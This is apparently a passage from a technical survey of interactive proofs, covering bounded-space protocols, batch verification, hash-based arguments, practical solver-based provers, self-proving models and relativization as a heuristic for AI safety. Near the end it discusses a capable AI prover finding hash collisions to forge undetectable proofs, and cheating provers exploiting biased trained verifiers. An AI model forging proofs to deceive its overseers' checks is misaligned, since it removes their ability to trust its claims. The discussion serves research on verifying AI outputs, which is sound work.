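If S is polynomial in n, so is the verifier's time, which proves Shamir's theorem again. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (Berger, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) gives the verifier's time as a polynomial in S plus a term almost linear in n. The introduction to *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* by Chen and colleagues gives 2^O(S) as the verifier's time, but in the original theorem this is the prover's time. In *Efficient Interactive Proofs for Non-Deterministic Bounded Space* (2023), Cook and Rothblum reduced the verifier's time for nondeterministic programs from about n + S³ to about n + S².

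The prover gains most on programs that use little memory. *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs* (Chua, 2017) gives the running time of Shamir's prover as at least 2^(S log T). Squaring the matrix removes log T from the exponent. If S is proportional to log n, then 2^O(S) is polynomial in n, so every problem in logarithmic space has a doubly efficient proof. With S = 20, the circuit multiplies 2⁶⁰ pairs per squaring, or about 10¹⁸, compared with an estimated 10²⁶ and 10¹²⁰ steps for the earlier provers.

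The general theorem also uses the proof for logarithmic space to verify a circuit's wiring. If a circuit is log-space uniform but its wiring polynomials are hard to evaluate, the verifier asks the prover for their values. A program with memory proportional to log s can compute these values, so the prover can use the matrix protocol to prove that they are correct.

With 1,000 bits of memory, however, the circuit multiplies 2³⁰⁰⁰ pairs of entries per squaring, even if the program finishes after a million steps. A circuit that simulates the program step by step would be much smaller, polynomial in T and S, and its prover would be fast. But its depth would be at least T, so the verifier would take longer to check the proof than to run the program.

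## Proving long computations that use little memory

GKR leaves a gap for programs that finish in far fewer than 2^S steps but must take them sequentially. Cook (2022) points out in *More Verifier Efficient Interactive Protocols for Bounded Space* that the prover's running time in the matrix protocol is polynomial in T only if T is at least 2^(cS) for some constant c. Cook's own protocol lowers the verifier's time to about S·log T + n, but its prover still takes 2^O(S) steps.

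For example, suppose a program scrambles a 1,000-bit state 2⁴⁰ times, using each result as the next input. At a billion scramblings per second, this takes about 18 minutes. Unless someone finds a shortcut, a circuit for this program has at least 2⁴⁰ layers, too many for GKR's verifier, and the matrix would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows, too many for the prover.

Evaluating a quantified formula by brute force is not in this gap, because T and 2^S are then polynomially related. But a solver that stores intermediate results to avoid repeating work can be in the gap, because it uses more memory and less time than brute force.

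### Many short claims in place of a long one

A configuration is the complete state of a program at one moment. If the program uses 1,000 bits of memory, its configurations are short enough to send, which suggests a simple protocol. The prover sends the configuration halfway through the computation. The verifier picks one half at random and asks for the configuration at its midpoint, and so on. After 40 rounds a single step is left, which the verifier checks itself. The honest prover does little more than run the program, and its messages total 5 kilobytes.

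However, this has the same weakness as following one random wire down a circuit: a cheating prover can confine the error to one half each time. Rothblum (2026), in *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Arguments for Bounded-Space from One-Way Functions*, puts the chance of catching the error at 1/T, or about one in a trillion here. In a debate, a second prover could direct the verifier to the false half. With only one prover, the verifier can't discard any of the pieces.

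The protocols of 2016, 2025 and 2026 therefore all begin with the prover sending configurations taken at regular intervals in the computation, which splits one claim about T steps into λ claims about T/λ steps each. With λ = 1,024, the example becomes 1,024 claims about 2³⁰ steps each. Checking them separately would not reduce the total work, since their lengths still add up to 2⁴⁰ steps. The verifier needs batch verification, which checks many claims together with much less work than separate checks would take.

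Checking a random sample of the claims isn't enough, because a cheating prover needs only one false claim to jump from the program's actual execution to one that ends in acceptance. If 1 of the 1,024 claims is false, a sample of ten includes it about 1% of the time. If 100 were false, a sample of fifty would include at least one of them over 99% of the time. A batch protocol therefore has to turn one error into many before it takes a sample.

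Berger and colleagues note that the known methods for batch proofs work only if each true statement has a single valid proof, or if the prover has only one acceptable answer at every point. Deterministic programs meet this condition because the starting configuration determines all later ones. Berger and colleagues also cite evidence that some NP problems have no efficient batch proofs of this kind.

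### From 2016 to 2026

In 2016, Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum found the first protocol for the gap. The table gives the longest running times each protocol can handle for programs with polynomial memory, when the prover runs in time polynomial in T and the verifier in time polynomial in n. The last column assumes n = 2²⁰ and δ = 0.1, and ignores the constants hidden in the O notation.

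| Protocol | Range of T | Exponent of n |
|---|---|---|
| Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum (2016) | n^O((log n)^δ) for a small constant δ | 1.3 |
| Berger and colleagues (2025) | n^O(√(log n / log log n)) | 2.2 |
| Chen and colleagues (2026) | n^O(log n) | 20 |

The 2016 and 2025 protocols start from an interactive proof for short computations and batch k copies of it, which gives a proof for computations k times as long. The verifier asks the same random questions in all k conversations, and the prover replies each time with a short checksum of its k answers. In the 2016 protocol, the prover then reveals parts of all k conversations, which takes at least k bits of communication. Berger and colleagues instead have the prover use GKR to show that the hidden conversations would lead the verifier to accept.

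The parties then keep only some of the conversations and repeat the procedure. By then the prover has seen the questions and could make up answers to fit them, so the verifier restarts each remaining conversation from each of its ℓ rounds with fresh questions. In the 2016 protocol, these restarts made the conversations ℓ times longer with each repetition. Berger and colleagues treat the restarts as ℓ separate conversations and compensate by discarding more of them.

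Each time their method extends a proof to longer computations, it multiplies the number of rounds by a power of log n and the length of each message by roughly the number of rounds. After r extensions, the messages are longer by a factor of about (log n)^(r²), up to constants in the exponent. This factor remains polynomial in n as long as r is at most about √(log n / log log n). Since each extension multiplies T by a power of n, this bound on r gives the range in the table.

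Chen and colleagues batch the computations themselves instead of proofs about them. This makes the protocol much simpler and extends its range.

### Checksums for a matrix that nobody sends

Suppose the prover makes k claims, each that the program gets from one configuration to another in t steps. Let M be the matrix with one row per claim, where each row lists the configurations the program actually passes through from that claim's starting configuration, at intervals of t/λ steps. The starting configurations determine M even if some of the claims are false. The row for a false claim ends in a different configuration from the one the prover claimed.

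With k = λ = 1,024 and configurations of 1,000 bits, M takes up about 131 megabytes. The prover sends only a checksum of each column, but the checksums still carry a lot of information about M. For example, working modulo 101, the checksum of a column with entries 5, 8, 2 and 7 consists of the plain sum, 22, and the sum weighted by position, 1·5 + 2·8 + 3·2 + 4·7 = 55.

If a cheating prover sends 25 and 64 instead, the two sums are off by 3 and 9. The only single change that explains this is adding 3 to the entry in position 9/3 = 3, so the prover has committed itself to the column 5, 8, 5, 7. If it sends 25 and 62, the changed entry would have to be in position 7/3, which is 36 modulo 101. The column has only four entries, so changing at most one of them cannot produce these sums.

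In general, 2d field elements per column are enough to determine up to d changes. The verifier doesn't know the true column, so it can't work out which entries the prover changed. Soundness requires only that at most one matrix both fits the checksums and differs from M in at most d rows.

### Finding a few rows that must be wrong

An interactive proof of proximity lets a verifier check a property of a long string while reading only a small part of it, but the verifier only has to reject strings that are far from every string with the property. Here the string is M, and its distance from another matrix is the number of rows in which they differ. The protocol selects about k/d of the rows and gives the verifier a new test for them. If M differs in more than d rows from every matrix with the required property, the selected rows fail the new test with high probability.

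Berger and colleagues adapted their version from a 2020 protocol by Guy and Ron Rothblum. It first uses GKR to turn the property into a claim about weighted sums of M's entries. The prover splits this claim into one about the upper half of the rows and one about the lower half. The verifier shuffles the lower half, so that wrong rows in the two halves rarely end up in the same place, and adds a random multiple of it to the upper half. The resulting matrix has half as many rows as before, with about the same number of wrong ones.

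With k = 1,024 and d = 32, five such foldings leave 32 rows, each a mixture of 32 original rows. The prover sends these folded rows. If M was far from having the property, many of them must be wrong, so the verifier can pick a few at random. Each row it picks depends on only 32 rows of M, so only those rows remain to be checked.

### The four steps

The full protocol of Chen and colleagues takes k claims about t steps each and proceeds as follows:

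1. The prover sends the checksums of M's columns.
2. M divides the k claims into kλ claims about t/λ steps. The parties run the whole protocol on these shorter claims. Since the verifier can't see the configurations, this run ends with a test that M has to pass instead of a verdict.
3. The prover gives a proof of proximity for the property that M has the announced checksums and passes the test. This leaves about k/d rows and a new test for them.
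4. The parties run the whole protocol on the claims in these rows, which are still about t steps each, and also check the new test.

The test in step 2 can be postponed because GKR's verifier needs the input only at the end, to evaluate a polynomial at one point. The recursion stops when t is so small that a circuit simulating t steps is shallow enough for GKR. When k is small, the prover sends M in full, and the parties continue with the shorter claims. The protocol starts this way because there is only one claim at first.

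Now suppose at least one of the k claims is false. The soundness argument depends on whether any matrix within d rows of M has the checksums the prover sent.

If no such matrix exists, M is far from having the property in step 3. The proof of proximity then selects rows that fail their new test, regardless of what happened in step 2.

If a matrix near M has the right checksums, it is the only one, and the prover committed to it before step 2 began. Call it M′. The verifier uses the checksums of the first and last columns to ensure that M′ begins and ends with the configurations in the k claims. If all the short claims in M′ were true, they would link up and make all k long claims true. But at least one long claim is false, so at least one short claim is too, and with high probability step 2 produces a test that M′ fails. No other matrix near M has the right checksums, so M is again far from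 having the property in step 3.

A cheating prover therefore gains nothing by choosing how many rows to falsify. In both cases, step 4 starts with fewer rows and a false claim about them, and the recursion continues until the verifier can check what is left.

### Counting the recursive calls

Let V(t, k) be the verifier's time for k claims about t steps. With d slightly larger than λ, step 4 has at most k/λ rows to deal with, so

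V(t, k) = V(t/λ, kλ) + V(t, k/λ) + a polynomial in λ and S.

Suppose T = λ^ρ. Each path through the recursion consists of splits, which divide t by λ and multiply k by λ, and reductions, which divide k by λ. A path ends after ρ splits. Since k starts at 1 and can't fall below it, there can never have been more reductions than splits. The number of paths that meet these conditions is the Catalan number

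C_ρ = (2ρ choose ρ)/(ρ + 1),

which also counts the ways to arrange ρ pairs of parentheses correctly. It is 5 for ρ = 3 and 42 for ρ = 5, and it is always less than 4^ρ.

A larger λ means fewer calls, but each of them costs more. Chen and colleagues balance the two by setting λ to about 2^√(log T). Then ρ is also about √(log T), so both the number of calls and the cost of each, apart from its dependence on S, are 2^O(√(log T)). The verifier's total time is

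2^O(√(log T)) · S²,

up to factors polynomial in log S and in the logarithm of the allowed error. For T = n^(log n), log T is (log n)² and its square root is log n, so 2^O(√(log T)) is polynomial in n. Rothblum independently obtained the same dependence on T, with a factor of S instead of S². Goldreich had asked in 2018 whether the 2016 protocol, which also has the factor S², could be improved in this way.

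For a program with one megabyte of memory, the factor S² is about 7 × 10¹³, so the protocol saves the verifier no work unless the program runs for many more steps than that. The constants are a more serious problem. For the scrambling program with 2⁴⁰ steps and an allowed error of 2⁻³⁰, the parameters in the proof by Chen and colleagues make d more than 40 million. The protocol only reduces batches of at least d² claims, which is over 10¹⁵, and this program can't be split into that many. The prover would therefore send billions of configurations. Chen and colleagues did not try to optimize for such sizes, but for now the protocol shows what is possible for very large inputs and is not a practical tool.

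### What is missing for all of PSPACE

A program with polynomial memory can run for much longer than n^O(log n) steps. Suppose it has n² bits of memory and runs for T = 2ⁿ steps. The 2026 protocol has a fast enough prover, but its verifier takes 2^O(√n) steps, which is far less than 2ⁿ but not polynomial. In GKR's matrix protocol, the verifier is fast, but the prover takes 2^O(n²) steps, or about Tⁿ. Nobody has a protocol in which both are fast enough.

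Chen and colleagues see a barrier for methods that use batch proofs as a black box. To handle computations longer than n^O(log n), batching k proofs would have to take only 1 + o(1) times as much communication as a single proof, where o(1) tends to zero. Each batching step multiplies the computation length T by at most a power of n, so reaching longer computations takes more than about log n steps. If each step doubled the communication, log n steps would multiply it by n, which is acceptable, but a number of steps that grows faster than log n would make it super-polynomial. They consider such an efficient batch proof hard to construct.

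They expect more from their direct method because it doesn't depend on such a batch proof, but so far it has the same limit. It makes two recursive calls at each level, so the number of calls grows like 4^ρ, which is polynomial in n only if ρ is O(log n). With λ polynomial in n, T is then at most n^O(log n). Handling larger T would probably require fewer calls.

### Trusting a hash function instead

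The gap closes if soundness only has to hold against cheating provers with limited computing power. Protocols with this weaker guarantee are called arguments. In 1992, Joe Kilian constructed one that works for all T and S and whose prover runs in time polynomial in T. Apart from reading the input, the verifier's work is polynomial in log T and the length of the hash values, and doesn't depend on S.

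Kilian's prover writes a record of the computation in a redundant form, called a probabilistically checkable proof, in which a few random spot checks reveal any false claim. This record is longer than the computation, so the prover can't send it. Instead, the prover divides the record into blocks, hashes them in pairs with a collision-resistant function, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until it has a single value of, say, 256 bits. It sends this value, and the verifier replies with a few random positions. For each position, the prover reveals the block and the hash values needed to recompute the final one. With 2⁵⁰ blocks, that is 50 hash values per position, or 1,600 bytes. To change a block after learning the positions, the prover would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

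Silvio Micali removed the interaction by using a hash function to choose the positions, so the whole proof is a single message. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) note in *How to Avoid Debate* that descendants of these protocols are already in wide use.

Rothblum shows that a weaker assumption is enough for deterministic programs: the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The verifier's time in his protocol is S + n times a polynomial in log T and the security parameter, which sets the strength of the cryptography. As in the 2026 protocol above, checksums fix the configurations before the verifier chooses the hash function, so the prover can't choose configurations to suit it. The prover can still send false hash values for some rows. If many are false, a random subset of the rows contains one. If few are, the rows that the recursion selects probably all have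 correct hash values, and the prover can no longer change what they stand for. A single recursive call per level covers both cases, which avoids the growth in the number of calls.

Some unproved assumption is unavoidable here. The best cheating strategy in any interactive proof needs only polynomial memory. If polynomial-size circuits could solve every problem in PSPACE, they could carry out this strategy, so limiting the prover to such circuits would make no difference. As Goldreich explains, showing that some argument can be broken by an unlimited prover but not by a limited one would therefore prove that PSPACE has no polynomial-size circuits, which nobody has done.

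For an AI prover, Kilian's protocol assumes that the system can't find a collision in the hash function. A generic search for a collision among 256-bit values takes about 2¹²⁸ evaluations, or ten trillion years at 10¹⁸ per second, so faster hardware alone is not a threat. The danger is that the system discovers a weakness in the function, as human researchers did when they found collisions for the widely used functions MD5 in 2004 and SHA-1 in 2017. The assumption therefore has to cover every attack that a very capable AI could devise, including attacks that no human cryptographer has thought of. If the assumption fails, the verifier can't detect a forged proof, because it passes the same checks as an honest one.

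Interaction makes such an attack harder. If the verifier picks the hash function at random from a large family at the start of the conversation, the prover has to find a collision before the conversation ends. With Micali's single-message proofs and a fixed, public function, the prover can search with no time limit before presenting a proof.

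## Provers that have been built from solvers and trained models

Many formulas take a good solver far less work than exhaustive search, and a prover built from the solver can save work too. In *Making IP=PSPACE Practical*, Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023) built a solver for quantified formulas that can also act as the honest prover, taking time proportional to the solver's own running time.

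### Decision diagrams as polynomials

Their solver uses binary decision diagrams (BDDs). A BDD is a flowchart for evaluating a formula. Each node tests one variable and has one exit for 0 and one for 1, and every path ends at "true" or "false". The variables appear in the same order on every path. The solver merges identical parts of the diagram and removes nodes where the variable's value makes no difference.

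The formula that is true when an odd number of its 60 bits are 1 has a truth table with 2⁶⁰ rows, but its binary decision diagram needs only 119 nodes. There is one node for the first variable and two for each of the others, because the nodes only have to record whether the number of ones so far is odd. However, the diagram for the middle bit of a product of two numbers is exponentially large in every variable order.

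A diagram also describes a polynomial. If a node tests x and its exits for 0 and 1 lead to parts with polynomials p₀ and p₁, the node's polynomial is (1 − x)·p₀ + x·p₁. The result has degree at most 1 in every variable and agrees with the formula on bits, so it is the polynomial that Shen's linearization produces. The prover can evaluate it at any point by working through the nodes from the bottom up. For the odd-number formula with only two bits, at x = 10 and y = 5 modulo 101, the two nodes for y have the values 5 and 1 − 5 = −4. The node for x then has the value −9·5 + 10·(−4) = −85, which is 16 modulo 101. With 60 bits, the evaluation takes 119 steps, one for each node.

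The verifier also asks about polynomials of degree 2, which arise when the solver joins two formulas with AND or OR. A finished diagram can't represent these, but an unfinished one can. Suppose the solver joins p and q with AND, and both diagrams begin by asking for x. The standard algorithm creates a new node for x, and then still has to join p₀ with q₀ and p₁ with q₁. At this moment the diagram stands for

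(1 − x)·p₀q₀ + x·p₁q₁,

which is the product pq after linearization in x. Handling the next variable linearizes the product in that variable too. If the solver proceeds one variable at a time and records what changes, its unfinished diagrams are the very polynomials that the verifier will ask about. Quantifiers need nothing new, because the solver sets the variable to 0 and to 1 and joins the two results with AND or OR.

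Let T be the solver's running time, which can be exponential, on a formula of size m with n variables. The prover obtains all the polynomials in time O(T), but evaluating each from scratch would take O(nT). Consecutive questions differ only in the values of two neighbouring variables, so the prover updates two levels of the diagram and reuses the rest, which reduces the time for all the answers to O(T). The verifier runs in time O(n²m) and accepts a false claim with probability at most 4nm/|F|.

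### What the proofs cost in practice

Couillard and colleagues tested their program, blic, on 172 false formulas from a 2022 solver competition, with a limit of ten minutes each. It solved 96 of them. Three established solvers solved 98, 91 and 87, and the one that solved 98 produced no certificates. Acting as the prover took blic about 2.8 times as much computation as building the diagrams, and the error probability stayed below about one in 800 million.

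They also used formulas about a game in which two players take turns placing dominoes on a row of squares. Whether a player can force a win is an alternating claim. The table compares blic with PGBDDQ, another BDD-based solver, which writes out a conventional proof for a separate program to check. The solving times include the time taken to produce the proof.

| Board size | Solving: blic | Solving: PGBDDQ | Data sent: blic | Proof size: PGBDDQ | Checking: blic | Checking: PGBDDQ |
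|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 s | 3.7 s | 1.2 MiB | 8.5 MiB | 0.01 s | 3.8 s |
| 25 | 1.6 s | 261 s | 24 MiB | 567 MiB | 0.14 s | 239 s |
| 40 | 25 s | 4,864 s | 132 MiB | 7,465 MiB | 0.95 s | 5,141 s |

Part of the difference comes from the programming language, since PGBDDQ and its checker are written in Python and blic in C++. But the language doesn't explain why the gap widens with board size. From size 25 to 40, the conventional checking time grows by a factor of 22 and blic's verification time by a factor of 7. The choice of formulas also favoured blic, because Couillard and colleagues left out a part of the competition whose formulas have many variables, where BDD-based solvers do badly.

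*iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026) extended the method to model checking, which decides whether a system meets a specification such as "from every reachable state, the system can get back to its initial state". The prover sends a list of the solver's operations, and the verifier checks the results without repeating the operations. When the prover was limited to 15 minutes, the verifier never took more than 3.6 seconds. The prover took between 1 and 2.8 times as long as the solver. The average slowdown compared with NuSMV, an established model checker that gives no such proof, was a factor of 5.84.

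These gains come with two limitations. The verifier's time depends on the length of the list, which can be exponential in the worst case. Also, to save memory, the verifier asks its questions in the order in which the solver worked, which requires assuming that the prover keeps no information from earlier questions, an assumption Shamir's theorem does not need.

### Removing variables by resolution

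The fastest satisfiability solvers build their proofs on resolution and don't use BDDs. Resolution works with clauses, each of which is an OR of variables and negated variables. From "x OR a" and "NOT x OR b", it derives "a OR b". A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when a series of these steps leads to the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies. The series is a certificate, but it can be exponentially long, and in extreme cases solvers have produced certificates of hundreds of terabytes.

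In 2024, Czerner and colleagues designed an interactive protocol for the Davis–Putnam procedure, an early form of resolution from 1960. The procedure removes one variable at a time by resolving every clause that contains x with every clause that contains NOT x. The prover needs polynomials that follow this step, and the usual arithmetization doesn't provide them, so Czerner and colleagues chose different rules: x becomes 1 − x, NOT x becomes x³, OR becomes a product and AND becomes a sum. Under these rules, a satisfied formula has the value 0.

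Let A be the sum of the polynomials for what remains of the clauses with x after removing x from them, B the same for the clauses with NOT x, and C the polynomial for all other clauses. The whole formula becomes

A(1 − x) + Bx³ + C = Bx³ − Ax + (A + C).

Resolving every pair of clauses gives AB + C. The verifier can compute this from the coefficients a₃ = B, a₁ = −A and a₀ = A + C, because a₀ + a₁ − a₁a₃ = C + AB. If NOT x became x instead of x³, x would have the single coefficient B − A, from which no one could recover AB. For the formula "x AND NOT x", the polynomial is x³ − x + 1, so a₀ + a₁ − a₁a₃ = 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, representing one empty clause.

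The verifier starts from the prover's claim about the last formula and works back to the original one. At each step, the prover sends a polynomial in one variable, and the verifier applies the rule above, or a similar one that removes duplicate variables from clauses, then picks a new random value. There are n(n + 1)/2 steps for n variables.

Czerner and colleagues generated 108 unsatisfiable formulas from families that many solvers find difficult, such as statements that too many pigeons fit into too few holes. Their program solved 79 of them within 20 minutes each. The verifier checked all 79 in about one ten-thousandth of the time that a conventional checker took to check the same procedure's resolution proofs. The prover was slower than the plain procedure by a nearly constant factor. They estimate that a prover that tries every assignment could handle at most 33 variables in 20 minutes,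 whereas theirs handled more than 50.

The protocol adds little computation to the procedure, but the procedure is obsolete. The modern solver kissat was about 100,000 times faster on these formulas.

### Two provers for any resolution proof

*A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) removes the restriction to Davis–Putnam by adding another prover. Its protocol, ResCertify, works for any resolution proof, including those that solvers find with more effective strategies.

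The provers encode the proof in three polynomials. One describes the clause at each position in the proof, and the other two give the positions of its parents, the two clauses it follows from. For every derived clause c with parents a and b, the product a·b·(1 − c) must be 0 on all assignments, because an assignment that satisfies both parents must also satisfy c. The verifier tests this and a few similar conditions at random points, in time proportional to the size of the formula plus the logarithm of the proof's length.

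For the test to be sound, the prover must have fixed the three polynomials before it learns the points. A second prover that doesn't know what the verifier asked the first makes this possible. The verifier can ask both about related points, and provers that make up answers as they go risk contradicting each other. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand but must not communicate during the conversation. The verifier can't check whether they do, so Czerner and his co-authors recommend such protocols for catching faults, not for security against an adversary.

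The experiments covered 2,890 unsatisfiable formulas with up to 250 variables and 1,688 clauses. All but 16 finished within an hour. On the larger formulas, the verifier was about 1,000 times faster than a conventional proof checker, and the prover took about 150 times as long as the solver picosat took to find the proof. The program does not test whether the provers' answers come from polynomials of degree at most 1 in each variable, so the measured times assume that the verifier trusts the provers on this point.

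### Proofs from winning strategies

Karthikeyan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE*, also start from a solver's certificate, but their verifier checks all of it. They aim for a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that a quantified formula is true or false and reveals almost nothing else.

One of their two methods uses Q-resolution, a version of resolution for quantified formulas. It resolves on "there exists" variables only. It may also drop a "for every" variable from a clause if all the clause's "there exists" variables come earlier in the quantifier order, since whoever picks the later value can always pick the one that doesn't help. For example, the claim

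∃y ∀z (y OR z) AND (NOT y OR z)

loses z from both clauses, and the remaining y and NOT y resolve to the empty clause. The claim is therefore false. The prover commits to the clauses in encrypted form, with each clause written as a polynomial whose roots are the code numbers of its entries. Each step of the derivation then becomes an equation between products of polynomials.

The other method uses Herbrand functions, which give a winning strategy for the side trying to refute the claim. In the example, the strategy always sets z to 0. The prover shows that each function depends only on earlier variables, substitutes the functions into the formula, and proves by ordinary resolution that the result is unsatisfiable.

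Karthikeyan and colleagues evaluated both methods on a 2007 collection of 1,136 formulas, using machines with 512 gigabytes of memory:

| | Q-resolution | Winning strategy |
|---|---|---|
| False formulas with a usable certificate | 351 | 322 |
| Verified | 328 | 283 |
| Longest time | 1.3 hours | about half an hour |
| Share verified within 100 seconds | 72% | 82% |

The remaining proofs ran out of memory. Neither method is better in general. One formula took 32 seconds by Q-resolution and about 2,000 by strategy, while another took about 4,000 seconds by Q-resolution and 22 by strategy.

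The times and success rates cover only formulas with short enough certificates. Some solver runs wrote more than ten gigabytes within five minutes, and Karthikeyan and colleagues excluded certificates over 25 megabytes because they expected each to take more than an hour. In a set of planning problems, a one-step plan took 2 seconds with the Q-resolution method and 6 seconds with the strategy method. A three-step plan took over 150 seconds with either method, and only one of the methods still worked for longer plans.

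The verifier's work grows with the number of clauses in the certificate times the length of the longest clause, so it is exponential if the certificate is exponentially long. This is the main difference from the BDD-based protocol, where an exponentially large diagram makes the prover's work infeasible but the verifier's work depends only on the formula.

### Models that learn to prove their answers

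All these provers follow a fixed program that is known to prove every true claim if it has enough time, but a trained model comes with no such guarantee. In 2024, Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed self-proving models, which must convince a fixed verifier that their answers are correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the verifier checks each answer when the model is in use, whereas most earlier work used a verifier only to train the model.

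Amit and her co-authors demonstrated the idea with greatest common divisors. Given 84 and 30, the model should output 6 along with the coefficients −1 and 3, because −1·84 + 3·30 = 6. The verifier checks that this equation holds and that 6 divides both inputs. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, so none can be larger than 6. The same checks reject any wrong answer, regardless of how the model produced it.

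A model can learn to write such proofs by imitating conversations in which an honest prover convinced the verifier. It can also learn by reinforcement, where it attempts its own proofs and training strengthens the behaviour behind those that the verifier accepts. Imitation requires a source of example conversations. Euclid's algorithm can produce them with little computation for common divisors, and a program such as blic could produce them for the quantified formulas that it can solve. Reinforcement requires no examples, but the model learns nothing until some of its attempts succeed.

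The resulting guarantee has two parts of very different strength:

- Soundness holds for every input. If the answer is wrong, no prover gets the verifier to accept it with probability more than s.
- Completeness holds on average. For an input drawn at random from a certain distribution, the model gives a correct answer and proves it with probability at least α.

A rejected answer may therefore be correct. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 990 of them correctly, and proves 900 of its correct answers. If s is negligible, the verifier accepts those 900 and rejects the other 100, of which 90 are correct. Rejection lowers the probability that an answer is correct only from 99% to 90%. A solver's timeout is also inconclusive. All 76 formulas that blic failed to solve in the competition test were false, but a user who saw only the timeout could not have known that.

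For a quantified formula, the verifier can also ask for a proof of the negation, because the negation of every PSPACE problem is also in PSPACE. In the domino games, blic needed almost exactly the same time for true and false formulas. A trained model might prove one or neither, and if it proves neither, the question stays open. The verifier can also let the model try again. If the chance of accepting a false claim is at most s in one attempt, it is at most k·s over k attempts. With s at one in a trillion, the chance over a million attempts is at most one in a million.

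Because the completeness guarantee is an average, a model can also meet it while failing on inputs that matter. A model with α = 95% may fail on every claim of a type that makes up 5% of the distribution. If the operator's model learned from common attacks, it may be unable to prove anything about unusual ones. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs from a different distribution.

For some claims, the honest prover needs no training. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) covers statistical claims about a model, which the honest prover can prove by running only a limited number of evaluations. The model's owner can therefore produce the proof directly.

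### When the verifier is also a trained model

Self-proving models need a hand-written verifier that has been proved sound, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, train the verifier along with the prover. They treat the protocol as a game in which each party has its own goal, and study when the game's stable outcomes amount to valid proof systems. They tested the approach on deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic and, with language models, on judging whether a program is correct.

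Training the verifier weakens soundness, because a verifier that rejects nearly all false claims in training may still accept one from a prover whose strategy did not appear there. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* makes the same distinction between a bound on false acceptance that holds for every prover strategy and an average error over a distribution of tasks.

In the protocol for different networks, the verifier's secret choice has to be a fair coin toss, and even a small flaw in it can matter a lot. Suppose a trained verifier picks the first network 90% of the time. This bias makes no difference against provers that guess at random. But if the networks are the same, a cheating prover that always answers "the first" passes 20 rounds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With a fair coin toss, that probability would be less than one in a million.

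## When the claim depends on human judgement

So far, anyone with the formula φ could evaluate it. Suppose φ instead stands for an expert's judgement of, say, whether a system still serves its users acceptably after attack x, patch y and follow-up z. A prover that knows what the expert would say in every case can still compute all its messages. But at the end of the protocol, the verifier has to evaluate φ's polynomial at a random field point, where the first bit of the attack might be 10 rather than 0 or 1. No such attack exists, so the verifier can't ask the expert to judge it.

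The expert's answers about real cases determine the polynomial's value at that point, but the verifier would need all of them to compute it. For example, suppose each case consists of two bits, and the expert approves when they are equal. The polynomial is xy + (1 − x)(1 − y), which equals 86 at x = 10 and y = 5, modulo 101. If the expert rejected the case (1, 1) instead, the polynomial would be (1 − x)(1 − y), which equals 36 at the same point. Every answer affects the value unless one of the coordinates is 0 or 1, so a verifier that lacks a single answer can't tell which value is right. For the operator's 60 bits, it would need 2⁶⁰ judgements.

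### The expert as a black box

Complexity theorists would model the expert as an oracle that answers each question in one step and always gives the same answer to the same question. A theorem relativizes if it remains true for every oracle, provided all parties have access to it. Exhaustive search works with any oracle, because the program can query the oracle where it would otherwise evaluate φ. The proof of Shamir's theorem doesn't relativize, and Fortnow attributes this to its use of algebra.

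*Relativization*, by Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues, traces the concept to Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay, who in 1975 constructed one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different. A proof that relativizes therefore cannot settle whether P equals NP. Many theorists took such conflicting oracles as a sign that a problem was beyond known techniques. Interactive proofs were the first natural counterexample, because IP and PSPACE are equal with some oracles and different with others, yet Shamir proved that they are equal when there is no oracle.

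*Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?* (Fortnow and Sipser, 1988) gives an oracle relative to which some problems in coNP have no interactive proof. A simple example illustrates why. Suppose a prover claims that an expert approves all 2⁶⁰ cases, when the expert rejects exactly one. The prover can behave just as an honest prover would if the expert approved everything, so the verifier notices only if it asks the expert about the rejected case. If the verifier asks a million questions, there are some cases it has less than a one in a trillion chance of asking about, and the rejected case could be one of them.

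*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992; journal version 1994) proved that IP differs from PSPACE with probability 1 relative to a random oracle, which picks each answer by an independent coin toss and never changes it. The separation is therefore not limited to oracles designed to defeat interactive proofs. The title refers to an earlier conjecture that whatever holds for almost all oracles also holds without one.

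Their proof uses the question of whether the oracle approves an odd number of n-bit cases. A program with little memory can answer it by going through the cases one at a time and tracking whether the count is odd. If a verifier queries the oracle on a million of 2⁶⁰ cases, the chance that it queries a particular case q is again less than one in a trillion. Changing the oracle's answer on q turns a true claim into a false one. If the prover keeps the same strategy, the verifier's probability of accepting falls by less than one in a trillion, so it stays far above the 1/3 permitted for a false claim. The verifier is therefore wrong for at least one of the two oracles. By pairing oracles this way, Chang and colleagues show that any given verifier fails on more than a third of them at every sufficiently large n, so the probability that it is right for every n is zero.

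They prove the same for coNP and for several provers that can't communicate with one another. These results hold however much computing power the provers have, so even a prover that knows every answer in advance can't convince the verifier.

### A heuristic for AI safety

Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute concluded in 2025 that an interactive proof result has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety, because the people who check AI systems' claims resemble oracles. One can ask them questions, but nobody can write their judgement down as a circuit or evaluate it at field points. By this standard, neither Shamir's theorem nor GKR helps with claims that depend on human judgement.

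Irving sets limits to the heuristic. He doesn't define exactly which results count as non-relativizing, and he would welcome an application that breaks the rule, because techniques that don't relativize are often stronger. The heuristic also doesn't apply where the check is formal, as with the verifier for greatest common divisors, which needs no human judgement. Relativizing is also not sufficient, because an oracle that all parties share can represent human intuition and its limits but not the limits of an AI system's own intuition.

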